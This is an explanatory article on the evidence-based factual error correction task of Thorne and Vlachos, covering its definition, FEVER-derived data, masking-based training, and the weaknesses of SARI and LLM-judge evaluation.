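# Evidence-based factual error correction: the task set by James Thorne and Andreas Vlachos

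## What the task asks: rewriting a claim instead of labelling it

Factual error correction is a natural language processing task in which a system receives a sentence that may be false, searches for evidence about it, and rewrites it so that the evidence supports it. Thorne and Vlachos (2021) proposed the task in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, as an extension of automated fact-checking. Until then, fact-checking systems had mostly returned a label. Given the sentence "Brown recluse spiders do not bite" and a Wikipedia passage on the spider's bite, such a system returns "refuted". A correction system returns a new sentence, such as "The brown recluse spider's bite sometimes requires medical attention", the example in the paper's opening figure.

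James Thorne was a doctoral student of Andreas Vlachos at the University of Cambridge at the time. The sixth chapter of Thorne's dissertation, *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (2022), covers the same work. In a preprint of the first version, *Factual Error Correction of Claims* (2020), Thorne and Vlachos gave two reasons for wanting corrections.

Rewriting a claim has two uses. One is to repair text that contains misinformation or has gone out of date. A newsroom, for example, might use such a system to update old articles when facts change. The other is to explain what is wrong with a claim. Thorne's running example is "Bullitt is a movie directed by Philip D'Antoni". According to Wikipedia, Peter Yates directed the film and D'Antoni produced it. The label "refuted" is right, but it doesn't show whether the error is in the film, the person or the job. The correction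 "Bullitt is a movie directed by Peter Yates" shows that the person is wrong. A bad correction is also informative, because it reveals a misreading of the evidence that a label alone would hide.

### FEVER and its by-product

Thorne and Vlachos set out to extend fact verification, in which a system is given a claim (a single factual sentence) and a few sentences of evidence. The system labels the claim according to whether the evidence supports it, refutes it, or does not settle the matter. A claim counts as supported if the average person, having read the evidence, would have reason to believe it. Thorne adds that the label describes how the claim relates to the evidence, and that the aim was never to build a system that tells truth from falsehood in general.

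The main dataset for this is FEVER, a collection of about 185,000 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and two collaborators released in 2018. Annotators built it in two stages. In the first, they read sentences from the opening sections of roughly 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote down simple facts that the sentences contained. Then they altered each fact, following six prompts:

- paraphrase it
- negate it
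- swap an entity or relation for a similar one
- swap an entity or relation for a dissimilar one
- make it more general
- make it more specific

The results were uneven. One annotator, asked for a dissimilar swap, replaced "truck" with "cat" in a claim about articulated trucks. Requests for a more general claim produced "The Godfather Part II is a work". In the second stage, annotators threw out claims like these, then searched Wikipedia for sentences that supported or refuted the remaining claims and chose a label for each. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Later papers call the selected sentences gold evidence, although on a sample of claims the annotators missed 28% of the sentences that a team of expert annotators with no time limit picked out.

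FEVER is useful for error correction because its makers kept each fact as it stood before the annotator altered it. For example, an annotator wrote "Brown recluse spiders bite" and negated it to get "Brown recluse spiders do not bite". The original fact can then serve as the target answer, or reference correction, for the altered claim. Thorne and Vlachos released these pairs as a separate dataset, which later papers call FECDATA.

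| | Supported | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 37,961 | 20,075 | 58,036 |
| Validation | 1,477 | 2,091 | 3,568 |
| Test | 1,593 | 2,289 | 3,882 |

Thorne gives the test total as 3,891, but the two classes add up to 3,882. Another 25,841 pairs belong to claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. The researchers also released these pairs but left them out of their experiments because there is no evidence from which to correct the claims.

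Most of the training claims in this dataset of errors are true because only some of the alterations made under the six prompts introduce an error. A paraphrase is normally as true as the original sentence, and so is a generalisation, such as changing "pianist" to "musician". The label from the second stage distinguishes the alterations that introduce an error from those that don't.

Another weakness of the references is that nobody wrote them as corrections, which is why Thorne calls them a silver standard. The original fact usually matches a sensible correction, but sometimes the two are unrelated. In *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*, Huang, Chan and Ji (2023) found the claim "Ragtime was released in 1965", about a film from 1981. The obvious fix is to change the year, but the reference is "Ragtime is the final film appearance of James Cagney", presumably because the annotator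 had started from that fact and replaced everything after the title. In their preprint, Thorne and Vlachos also raise the broader concern that errors annotators made up on request may not resemble the errors people make in real documents.

### The definition

Let *c* be the claim and *E(c)* the evidence that the system retrieves for it, here from Wikipedia. The system must produce a corrected claim *c′* such that

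*E(c)* ⊨ *c′*

where ⊨ means that the evidence on the left supports the sentence on the right. Fact verification has the same inputs and the same retrieval step. What changes is the output, from one of three labels to a sentence.

The formula alone is too easy to satisfy, because a system could just copy any sentence from the evidence. So Thorne lists three requirements for *c′*. It must be intelligible, which means grammatical and understandable without the evidence or any other context. "Its bite sometimes requires medical attention" would fail, since a reader who does not know what "its" refers to cannot judge whether the sentence is true. The retrieved evidence must support *c′*, so that a model gets no credit for making things up. And *c′* must address the error in the original claim without adding unrelated information.

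A correction must be supported by the evidence, not just true. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the claim said that the sitcom *Fuller House* would not air on Netflix, and the evidence described it as a Netflix original series. A system trained by Thorne and Vlachos's method changed the claim to say that the show isn't airing on HBO. That was accurate when the show premiered, but the evidence does not mention HBO. Huang and colleagues call a correction faithful if the given evidence supports it.

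A correction must address the error in the claim. Thorne gives the example of rewriting "France is in North America" as "France is a republic". The new sentence is intelligible, and any encyclopedia article on France will support it, but it does not correct the error about geography. "France is in Europe" would.

*Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder case. Its system changed "LinkedIn is based in Spain" to "LinkedIn is not based in Spain", where the reference has "the United States". The paper lists this as a failure, while granting that the rewrite is logically valid. Yet the rewrite seems to meet all three requirements. It is intelligible. Evidence that the company has its headquarters in the United States supports it. It also addresses the error without adding anything unrelated. Thorne lists adding a negation among the acceptable ways to correct the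 claim about *Bullitt*.

If the evidence refutes a claim, it supports the claim's negation, more or less by definition. A system that grammatically inserted "not" into every refuted claim would therefore always meet all three requirements, but its corrections would add no information beyond the label "refuted". The task definition does not require corrections to be informative. In practice, that standard comes from the reference corrections in the data, which usually name the right country or director.

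Each claim has only one reference correction, so a system that makes a different valid correction looks wrong when compared with it. Thorne lists four ways to correct the *Bullitt* claim: negate it, name Yates as the director, change "directed" to "produced", or keep D'Antoni as director and name a film that he did direct. (The last would need evidence beyond the sentence about *Bullitt*.) The claim about the brown recluse spider has the same problem. Its reference is "Brown recluse spiders bite", whereas the correction in the paper's figure stays close to the wording of the evidence and adds the detail about medical attention. Most readers would probably accept both, and might prefer the second.

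### Two neighbouring tasks

Grammatical error correction also takes in a faulty sentence and returns a better one. It fixes language learners' mistakes while preserving the intended meaning, so it needs no outside source of information. Factual error correction has to change the meaning, and the system must look up evidence to determine how.

The task in *Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification* (Shah, Schuster and Barzilay, 2019) is more closely related, and Thorne and Vlachos extended that paper's approach. Shah and colleagues wanted to keep Wikipedia up to date. Their system takes an outdated sentence and a short statement of the new fact, and changes the sentence as little as possible to make the two agree. In one example, the article says that 28 of a company's 42 minority stakeholdings are significant, and the new information is that 23 of 43 are. Shah and colleagues point out that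 negating the old sentence would not help, since an encyclopedia needs the new figures.

The word "claim" means different things in the two papers. Shah and colleagues use it for the new fact, which they trust, and they edit the Wikipedia sentence to match. Thorne and Vlachos use it for the sentence that may be wrong, and they trust Wikipedia as the evidence for correcting it.

The swapped roles rest on two assumptions that Thorne and Vlachos dropped. The system of Shah and colleagues is given the one relevant fact, so it never has to look for evidence. That fact always contradicts the sentence, so something always needs changing. A person checking a sentence found online doesn't know where the evidence is or whether the sentence is false. Thorne and Vlachos therefore require the system to retrieve its own evidence, and they make no assumption about whether the claim is true.

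### The objection from Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues object to both of those changes. On retrieval, they argue that a system can be right by luck. Suppose the search returns passages on French cheese, but the language model still writes "France is in Europe" because it learned that fact in training. The answer matches the reference, but the model didn't base it on the evidence, and relying on training in this way can produce a falsehood on another claim. To prevent this, they give every system the gold evidence.

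This criticism doesn't seem to apply to the definition. *E(c)* stands for the evidence the system retrieved, so a lucky guess with no support in that evidence fails by Thorne and Vlachos's own rule, and Thorne had human raters check for such support. The criticism does apply to automatic scoring, because comparing an answer with the reference doesn't show whether it was lucky or grounded in the evidence. Opportunities for luck are not rare. In the preprint's experiments, Thorne and Vlachos found that the top two retrieved passages included some of the annotators' evidence for only 63% of claims, although other passages may have worked as well. Using gold evidence removes the problem, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to update a real knowledge base has to find the evidence first.

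Huang and colleagues also object that, because of how the data was created, Thorne and Vlachos require systems to alter a claim even when the evidence supports it. Huang and colleagues instead define the task so that a system must return a supported claim unedited.

The charge fits the preprint better than the later dissertation. In the preprint, Thorne and Vlachos propose offering a correction whatever the claim's label, arguing that a rewrite sums up the evidence for the reader and helps to resolve half-truths. In the dissertation, Thorne treats copying a supported claim unchanged as expected behaviour, and the human raters could answer that no correction was needed. The formula also permits copying, since a supported claim already satisfies the condition on *c′*.

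The references are another matter, and here the complaint has more force. For a supported claim the reference is still the fact from before the alteration. If an annotator turned "pianist" into "musician", the claim is true, the reference says "pianist", and a system that sensibly leaves the claim alone fails to match. Santra and colleagues print a case of this kind in which only the word order differs. The claim reads "A U.S. state is Phoenix, Arizona" and the reference "Phoenix, Arizona is a U.S. state". (Phoenix is a city, so both are false, despite the label.)

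But Santra and colleagues also give examples of supported claims whose reference is identical to the input, so a system loses marks for changing them. Their system rewrote "An American directed One True Thing" as "Carl Franklin directed One True Thing". This is correct and more useful, but it lost marks for every word it changed. The system also lost marks for contradicting the claim that great white sharks have never killed people, which the dataset counts as true. On SARI, an automatic score that compares a system's edits with the reference, the system averaged 64.0 on refuted claims and 34.1 on supported ones.

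Some of the identical references may have been added later. The preprint describes the original data as consisting only of altered claims, but Santra and colleagues used a version prepared by Huang and colleagues, which treats supported claims as already faithful. Because the test set includes both identical and changed references for supported claims, a system scores lower on the Phoenix example if it never edits such claims, and on the Carl Franklin example if it always tries to improve them.

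## How a system learns to correct without seeing corrections

Because FEVER's makers kept the original facts, a correction system can learn to write the original fact from the altered claim and the evidence. Thorne and Vlachos trained a model this way, but only to estimate how well a system could do with ideal data. Hardly any other dataset pairs altered claims with the original facts. Claims with evidence and a verification label are much easier to find, for example in SciFact for scientific claims and Climate-FEVER for climate claims. Thorne and Vlachos therefore used distant supervision for their main method, which means training on data made for another purpose.

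The system learns by using evidence to restore words hidden from a claim. When the hidden word is a year, it learns to look for the year in the evidence. If it then receives a false claim with the wrong year hidden, it should fill in the right one.

### From claim to correction

The system first looks for evidence in Wikipedia. GENRE, a language model that reads a sentence and writes out page titles, predicts which pages are relevant. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR) ranks passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from those pages. It turns the claim and each passage into vectors, and scores a passage by the inner product of its vector with the claim's. The system keeps the top two passages, since Thorne got lower scores with one or three. (In Thorne's implementation, DPR searches all of Wikipedia, and the system then drops passages from pages that GENRE did not predict.)

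Next, a component called the masker replaces some of the claim's words with blanks. The corrector then reads the masked claim and the evidence, and writes a sentence. In Thorne's notation, where *c* is the claim and *E(c)* the retrieved evidence:

*c̃* = Mask(*c*, *E(c)*)

*c′* = Corr(*c̃*, *E(c)*)

The corrector is T5-base, a Google language model with about 220 million parameters. It was originally trained to fill gaps in text, but without evidence. In this system it takes the masked claim and the passages as input in one string, and is never shown which words the blanks replaced.

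The training target is the claim before masking. Training minimises −log *p*(*c* | *c̃*, *E(c)*), making the original claim *c* as probable as possible given the masked claim *c̃* and the evidence *E(c)*. Thorne's example is "John Goodman had the lead role in The Babe". The masker hides the film's title, and according to the evidence, Goodman's performances include lead roles in *The Babe* and *The Flintstones*. The corrector should write "The Babe", and training would penalise "The Flintstones" even though it would be just as true.

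At test time the claim may be false, as in "Ghost, the film was released in 1994". If the search finds a passage dating the film to 1990 and the masker hides the year, the corrector receives "Ghost, the film was released in" followed by a blank. It was trained to fill such blanks from the evidence, so it writes "1990", which corrects the claim.

In the run Thorne and Vlachos report, the masker hid other words and left "1994" in place. The evidence gave the right year, but the corrector couldn't make a suitable correction. T5 writes out the whole sentence, so in principle it could change a visible word, but its training discourages this because the visible words reappear unchanged in the target of every training example. If the masker hides nothing, the corrector copies the claim.

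### Did the corrector also practise on false claims?

It matters which claims the corrector learns to restore. Suppose the training data includes "Bullitt is a movie directed by Philip D'Antoni", with the name hidden. According to the evidence, Peter Yates directed the film, but the target is still "Philip D'Antoni", so training penalizes the model for giving the right answer.

Accounts of the training data differ. *Converge to the Truth* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the corrector as trained only on supported claims. *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) says this is typical of such systems. Thorne and Vlachos also say in their preprint that the evidence supports the claim during training.

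But in his dissertation, Thorne states the training objective for any claim, and his table of training data lists refuted claims alongside supported ones. That table also covers the model trained directly on corrections, so the refuted claims may be listed only for that model. Thorne and Vlachos's code release, *acl2021-factual-error-correction*, is more suggestive because its commands train the corrector with the label setting "all". The commands may not be an exact record of the experiments, as they use a different learning rate from the one Thorne reports choosing. Still, it seems more likely than not that the training data included refuted claims.

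If they were, about 35% of the targets were false sentences. To get a model that writes errors, He and colleagues trained T5-base only on false targets, having it restore masked false claims from the evidence. When they then gave it masked versions of true claims, it produced false ones, which they used to train a separate corrector.

The 2021 corrector would have been penalized for true answers much less often. Supported claims outnumber refuted ones by almost two to one, and random masking often hides words other than the error, which are harmless to restore. False answers also vary from claim to claim, while the true answer is usually in the evidence, so the answer in the evidence remains the best single guess. Even so, these penalties may have caused some of the system's mistakes.

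If the refuted claims were included, the corrector would also need less supervision than the phrase "distant supervision from fact verification" implies. With random masks, its training would require only claims with relevant evidence, regardless of whether they are supported or refuted.

### Choosing what to hide

No dataset marks which words in a claim are wrong, so the masker cannot be trained directly to mask them. Thorne and Vlachos compared five substitutes for these missing labels.

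The black-box masker starts from a fact verification classifier, a BERT language model trained to label claims. A diagnostic tool called LIME removes various words from the claim, records how the classifier's predictions change, and fits a simple linear model that gives each word a weight. The masker then blanks out the most influential words. It is called "black-box" because LIME needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The method is slow, taking about a day to mask the training data on one graphics processor.

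Shah and colleagues built the white-box masker for their work on updating Wikipedia. It adds a layer inside a verification classifier. For each word, this layer predicts whether hiding it would change the label from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information", and a penalty limits how many words it hides. The masker needs only one pass per claim. With gold evidence, it always hid at least one word, but with retrieved evidence it hid nothing in 41% of claims.

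Both of these maskers find words that matter to the label, but those words are not necessarily the incorrect ones. In the claim about *Bullitt*, the film's title matters as much as the director's name, because nobody could check the claim if either were missing.

The language-model masker does not use a verification classifier. It uses BERT to measure each word's surprisal, which is higher the less probable the word is in its context, and masks the words with the highest surprisal. This relies on BERT having learned enough about the world to give false words a low probability, but it may also give a low probability to an obscure but correct name.

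The other two maskers were meant as simple baselines. One hides words at random, about half of them in these experiments. The other, which Thorne calls heuristic, hides every word in the claim that does not appear in the retrieved evidence. In the *Ghost* example, it would hide "1994" if 1990 is the only year in the passages.

The heuristic depends on the claim and the evidence using the same words. Santra and colleagues, who still use it as a baseline in 2026, blame this for its weaker results on FEVER, where the evidence often paraphrases the claim. On scientific claims, whose wording varies less, the heuristic did about as well as their own masker.

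Thorne's running example shows both ways the heuristic can fail. The evidence sentence calls *Bullitt* a "film directed by Peter Yates and produced by Philip D'Antoni" and contains every word of the claim except "movie". The heuristic would therefore hide "movie", which is correct, and leave the wrong director in place.

### How often the corrections worked

Thorne had human raters judge 200 outputs from each system. The table gives the share that the evidence supported and the share that corrected the claim. "Supervised" means trained on FEVER's original facts.

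| Corrector | Evidence | Training masks | Test masks | Supported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, supervised | Gold | none | none | 88.9% | 68.9% |
| T5, supervised | Retrieved | none | none | 64.7% | 48.9% |
| T5 | Retrieved | Random | Heuristic | 57.9% | 40.0% |
| T5 | Retrieved | Random | Black-box | 42.2% | 24.0% |
| T5 | Retrieved | White-box | White-box | 41.7% | 23.9% |
| T5 | Retrieved | Heuristic | Heuristic | 38.0% | 20.0% |
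| T5 | Retrieved | Black-box | Black-box | 37.0% | 19.8% |
| BERT, no further training | none | none | Heuristic | 20.7% | 15.0% |
| Shah and colleagues | Gold | White-box | White-box | 10.7% | 5.0% |

With 200 outputs, each share has a margin of error of up to seven percentage points, so the differences among the systems scoring between 19.8% and 24.0% could be due to chance. The best distantly supervised system, which uses the two baseline maskers, scores clearly higher than those systems.

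Shah and colleagues' system did badly even with gold evidence, and raters found only about a third of its sentences intelligible. Its corrector is an older type of neural network that reads the evidence and the masked claim separately and can copy words from the evidence. Thorne asked the system's developers for advice on settings, but changing them didn't help. T5 corrected 23.9% of claims using the same masker and worse evidence, so most of the improvement probably comes from replacing the corrector with a large pretrained model.

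The BERT row tests whether a model needs the evidence. This BERT fills the blanks from what it learned in its original training, which included Wikipedia. The heuristic masker uses the evidence to choose the blanks, but BERT never sees it. BERT still corrected 15.0% of claims. Huang and colleagues worry about this kind of lucky correction, although here the raters checked that the evidence supported the result.

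### Why random masks made better training

Switching to random masks in training, while keeping the heuristic masker at test time, doubled the share of corrected claims from 20.0% to 40.0%. Thorne attributes this to random masks letting the corrector explore more of the task, while the other maskers keep hiding the same kinds of words. Thorne adds that the black-box and white-box maskers rely on a classifier that has already seen the training claims. The classifier may behave differently on new claims, in which case the corrector trains on masks unlike those it will get at test time.

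For the heuristic masker, there seems to be a more specific reason. It hides the words that are missing from the evidence. In training, the corrector has to produce those words, so it learns to rely little on the evidence when filling blanks. But at test time the blank covers an error, and the replacement is usually in the evidence. Random masks hide many words that do appear in the evidence, so they train the corrector to look there.

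The scores fit this account. The SARI component for words that a system adds rose from .041 to .155 when Thorne replaced heuristic training masks with random ones.

### Two headline figures from different systems

In the 2021 paper's abstract, Thorne and Vlachos say that their method made five times as many accurate corrections as the system of Shah and colleagues and raised SARI by .125, but these figures describe different configurations.

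The introduction gives the share of accurate corrections as 24%, about five times 5.0%. This matches the result for T5 with black-box test masks, though the white-box system's 23.9% also rounds to 24%. The SARI gain comes from the system with heuristic test masks, which scored .478, compared with .353 for Shah and colleagues with gold evidence (47.8 and 35.3 on the later scale of 0 to 100).

Reporting the heuristic system throughout would have made the method look better, with eight times as many corrections and the same gain in SARI. The black-box system's gain is smaller, but its exact size is unclear because Thorne gives its SARI as .419, while the three components printed beside it average .449, the value Chen and colleagues use.

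Chen and colleagues also had three students rate 100 outputs of the 2021 method. The students judged that it had corrected the errors in 55.3% of cases with heuristic masks and 51.3% with masks from a verification model. Thorne's figures are 40.0% and 24.0%. If Chen and colleagues trained the corrector on supported claims only, as they describe, that could explain part of the difference. But they used different raters and questions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the training data mattered.

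### Where the corrections fail

A masker can leave the error visible, as with *Ghost*, or it can hide too much, which Thorne and Vlachos call over-erasure. The black-box masker hid more than five tokens in a row in 15% of claims and four in a row in 32%, compared with 3% and 9% for the heuristic masker. Claims average nine or ten tokens, so a gap of five removes about half the sentence. The corrector then has too little text to identify what the claim was about. If only "France is" remains of "France is in North America", it may well write "France is a republic".

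Sometimes a correction falls short because the evidence lacks the needed fact. For the claim "Poldark aired on HBO", the search found passages about the television series that did not name the right channel, so the corrector wrote "Poldark premiered on TV". This removes the error but doesn't tell the reader who broadcast the series.

The ratings suggest that weak evidence is a large part of the problem. Replacing gold evidence with retrieved evidence lowered the supervised model's score by 20 points, from 68.9% to 48.9%. With retrieved evidence, training without reference corrections lowered the score by only another 8.9 points, to 40.0%. On these numbers, it makes sense to spend money on improving search before paying annotators to write corrections.

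The preprint's human evaluation showed the opposite. Retrieved evidence lowered the supervised model's share of corrections only from 85.1% to 81.3%, while the best distantly supervised system reached 30.6%. Some of that gap exists because the evaluation left out the heuristic masker, but it's not clear why retrieval mattered so much less.

Training on reference corrections also raises SARI scores more than better evidence retrieval does. A supervised T5-base trained by He and colleagues scored 79.5 with gold evidence and 74.2 with retrieved evidence, far above the 47.8 of the 2021 method. Chen and colleagues found that gold evidence raised the 2021 method only to 48.3. One reason for the gap is that the supervised model was trained on tens of thousands of the facts annotators started from, and its SARI score rises when it reproduces the wording of those facts. A distantly supervised system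 can correct the same error in other words and score lower.

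## How to tell whether a correction is good

An automatic score can only compare a correction with a reference, so Thorne and Vlachos relied mainly on human raters. They recruited four colleagues from their lab who knew fact verification but hadn't worked on error correction. The raters didn't know which system had written a sentence. Following the task's three requirements, they judged in order whether the sentence was intelligible, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it corrected the error. A sentence that failed one question automatically failed the later ones. The last question had three possible answers: the sentence improves on the claim in light of the evidence, it ignores the claim and adds something unrelated, or the claim needed no correction. Two raters independently judged 20% of the outputs. Their agreement on the three questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92,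 0.92 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement is automatic, because two raters who both reject a sentence as unintelligible can't disagree about it on the later questions.

The option "no correction was needed" makes the percentages of corrected claims harder to interpret. About 41% of the test claims are true, so if that answer doesn't count as a correction, a system that rightly leaves true claims unchanged cannot reach 100%. This may be one reason why the evidence supported 88.9% of the best supervised model's outputs while only 68.9% counted as corrected.

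Later papers changed the questions that raters answered. The study by He and colleagues changed them only slightly, but its raters were strict about extra information. ChatGPT, shown eight examples, produced supported sentences 90.0% of the time but corrected the error only 42.0% of the time. Given "The IPhone 4 is only a computer", it wrote that the phone is a smartphone designed and marketed by Apple. He and colleagues consider the part about Apple irrelevant, though many readers wouldn't mind it.

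The raters in the study by Huang and colleagues judged whether an output was intelligible, factual and faithful to the evidence. They did not judge whether it corrected the error, so "France is a republic" would pass, and so would any true claim that a system left unchanged. A system that never edited anything would therefore score about 41% for faithfulness if the sample had the same mix of claims as the test set.

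### SARI on one claim

Human rating is too slow for everyday development, so most papers report SARI, which Wei Xu and colleagues designed in 2016 for text simplification. It compares the claim, the system's output and the reference:

SARI = (F1 of kept words + F1 of added words + precision of deleted words) / 3

Precision is the share of the system's choices that match the reference, recall is the share of the reference's choices that the system also made, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

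Huang and colleagues give an example that shows how this works. The claim is "Simon Pegg was born on February 14th, 1860", and the reference changes the year to 1970. Their system, ZeroFEC, wrote "Simon Pegg was born on 14 february 1970". Ignoring capitals and punctuation:

- **Keep:** the output keeps six words, all of which the reference also keeps, but it misses "14th". Precision is 1, recall is 6/7 and F1 is .923.
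- **Delete:** it deletes "14th" and "1860", and the reference deletes only "1860". Precision is .5.
- **Add:** it adds "14" and "1970", and the reference adds only "1970". Precision is .5, recall is 1 and F1 is .667.

The mean is .697, or 69.7 out of 100, for a sentence that means the same as the reference. The full version of SARI also compares sequences of two, three and four words and averages the results, so changing the word order lowers the score more.

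| Output | Single words only | Full SARI |
|---|---|---|
| … February 14th, 1970 (same as the reference) | 100 | 100 |
| … 14 february 1970 (correct, other format) | 69.7 | 44.2 |
| … February 14th, 1971 (wrong year) | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| … February 14th, 1860 (claim unchanged) | 31.1 | 30.5 |

A correction that replaces one wrong year with another scores 22 points higher than one that gives the right date in a different format. The correction with the wrong year gets no marks for the word it adds, but full marks for the words it keeps and deletes.

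Extra references would help with dates, but possible corrections often differ in content too. For the claim "Sonny & Cher are rock singers", the evidence calls them a pop music duo who started out as R&B backing singers. The reference is "Sonny & Cher are R&B singers". ZeroFEC wrote "Sonny & Cher are a pop music duo", which Huang and colleagues list as an error because it is less specific than the reference. It is arguably the better description, but the words it adds earn no credit because none of them are in the reference.

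### Two correlations with human judgement

Two papers compared SARI with human ratings and got results that seem to conflict. Thorne and Vlachos report Pearson correlations of .92 with "supported" and .91 with "corrected". On FEVER, Huang and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of .37 with factuality and .38 with faithfulness. Tau is often lower than Pearson's coefficient on the same data, but the results probably differ mainly because one study compared systems and the other compared single outputs.

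Huang and colleagues had raters judge four systems. SARI and the factuality ratings rank five of the six pairs of systems in the same order, so Kendall's tau computed across systems would be (5 − 1)/6, or .67. The reported tau of .37 must therefore have been computed over individual outputs.

Thorne and Vlachos don't say what they compared to get their correlation of .91, but their figures fit a comparison across the ten systems they rated. For the eight systems that were not fully supervised, the printed SARI scores and shares of corrected claims correlate at .74. Adding the two supervised models, with SARI scores taken from He and colleagues, raises the correlation to .92.

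If so, the two findings are compatible. Averaging over many outputs cancels much of the noise, so SARI can separate systems that are far apart in quality. It is much less reliable for a single correction. Assuming yes-or-no ratings and few tied scores, a tau of .38 means roughly that a faithful output scores higher on SARI than an unfaithful one a little more than three times in four.

SARI can also rank systems that are close together in the wrong order. In 2021, BERT with heuristic masks scored .438, higher than four T5 systems that corrected more claims.

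Other automatic scores were no better overall. Huang and colleagues tried three that are used to check summaries for faithfulness. The best of them, QAFactEval, matched SARI on FEVER but fell behind on scientific claims. It generates questions whose answers appear in the text, and a single claim contains only about two such answers, compared with more than ten in a typical summary.

The F1 of kept words was the SARI component that correlated best with the 2021 ratings, at .95 for "supported" and .93 for "corrected". This is a little worrying because a system can keep most of the right words by changing nothing, and the ten systems did not include one that always did so.

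### The score for doing nothing

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CECOR*, ran that test on FECDATA, scoring the unchanged claims as if they were corrections, alongside several published systems and their own, CECoR. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the outputs from 0 to 1.

| System | SARI | GPT-4o-mini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim unchanged | 56.12 | 0.10 |
| VENCE (Chen and colleagues) | 51.17 | 0.20 |
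| LIFE (He and colleagues) | 61.35 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown eight examples | 71.71 | 0.84 |
| CECoR, 3 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 72.65 | 0.49 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 55.84 | 0.94 |

By SARI, doing nothing beats VENCE and also beats the version of CECoR that the judge liked best.

Part of the reason is how the code handles division by zero. If a system deletes nothing, its proportion of correct deletions is 0/0. The original code, which Xu and colleagues published on GitHub, treats this as 0. A later version from Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and code, treats it as 1. This raises the score for the unchanged claim about Simon Pegg from 30.5 to 63.8, well above the score for the correct date in another format.

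Zhu and colleagues report a deletion score of 100 for the unchanged claims, so their code evidently treats 0/0 as 1. Under the original rule, leaving the claims unchanged would score about 21 instead of 56.12.

Human ratings also show that a system can score well while correcting few claims. When He and colleagues trained a T5-base model on just eight examples, it scored 51.89, above the 2021 method's 47.8, but raters found that it had corrected only 5.3% of the claims. In both examples that the paper prints, the model returned the claim unchanged.

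### Language models as judges

An LLM judge, a large language model that scores another system's output, doesn't reward word overlap in this way, but it has other biases. On FECDATA, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the only LLM judge and had no human raters. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the reward during CECoR's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model tries out corrections and adjusts to earn higher scores. CECoR may therefore have learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly as well as how to correct claims.

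They used two more judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on HOVER, a dataset of claims that each take several pieces of evidence to check.

| System | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim unchanged | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| CECoR 1B, before reinforcement learning | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| CECoR 1B, after | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| CECoR 3B, before | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| CECoR 3B, after | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
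| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score by 0.28 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and by 0.07 when DeepSeek was, but lowered it by 0.02 when Gemini was. The larger model's score rose under all three judges, by 0.38 with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.12 with Gemini. The choice of judge also affects which system scores higher. GPT-4o-mini scores the larger CECoR model above its own unaided corrections, DeepSeek scores the two equally, and Gemini scores GPT-4o-mini's corrections higher.

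The three judges' trends are consistent for the weak systems, and all three judges rank making no correction last. Their trends differ for the strongest systems, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as consistent. The 0.94 on FECDATA is probably too high for the same reason.

Zhu and colleagues created the false HOVER claims by inserting errors into true ones, so an unchanged claim should always score 0. Unchanged claims instead scored 0.03 to 0.09, which suggests that some insertions did not make the claim false or that the judges missed some errors.

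### The same model at 35.50 and 79.45

SARI scores from different papers are often not comparable. Huang et al. and He et al. both trained T5-base on FECDATA's reference corrections, gave it gold evidence, and tested it on 3,882 claims with the same split of true and false. Huang et al. report a SARI of 35.50, and He et al. report 79.45.

The references and the rule for 0/0 probably explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues want systems to leave true claims alone, so the reference for a true claim should be the claim itself. A perfect output then adds and deletes nothing. It scores 100 with the Hugging Face code but 33.3 with the original rule, because only the words it keeps add to its score.

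Huang and colleagues don't say how their code treats 0/0, but there is a clue in the work of Santra and colleagues, who used the same version of the data. Their score for ZeroFEC with gold evidence, 40.77, is almost the same as the 40.65 that Huang and colleagues report, so the two papers probably score alike. On true claims, the two versions of their own system average 31.5 and 34.1. Santra and colleagues attribute these low averages to SARI's penalty for unnecessary changes and to faulty annotations. But if the code treats 0/0 as 0, the averages are close to the highest possible. (They can slightly exceed 33.3 because some true claims have a reference that differs from the claim.)

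With 41% of the claims true, even a perfect system would score only about 73 under this scoring method, so the 79.45 that He and colleagues report would be impossible.

That still leaves a large gap between 73 and 35.50, and the model seems to have been worse than similar ones. Huang and colleagues' raters found 50.9% of its outputs faithful, not far above the 41% expected from leaving every claim unchanged. For similar models with gold evidence, raters judged 88.9% of outputs supported in 2021 and 89.3% in the study by He and colleagues. The raters and samples differed, but probably not enough to explain this. The model may have been trained differently or given the evidence in a different form. Huang and colleagues report that ZeroFEC outperforms a fully supervised model, but the supervised model they used was unusually weak.

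Different scoring rules may also have affected comparisons within a single paper. When He and colleagues compared LIFE with VENCE, they scored LIFE with the Hugging Face code but copied VENCE's score from Chen and colleagues. LIFE scored 10.59 points higher, and 9.99 of those points came from deletions, the component most sensitive to the rule for 0/0. LIFE also scored about ten points higher when Zhu and colleagues scored both systems themselves. However, VENCE's score for added words was only 5.98 in their test, compared with 34.6 in the original, so their run of VENCE may have gone wrong.

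### Do FEVER's errors resemble real ones?

A perfect score on FECDATA would show that a system can undo the changes FEVER's annotators made. Thorne and Vlachos warn that real errors may differ from these changes, that the data is skewed towards popular subjects, and that political or scientific uses would need more work.

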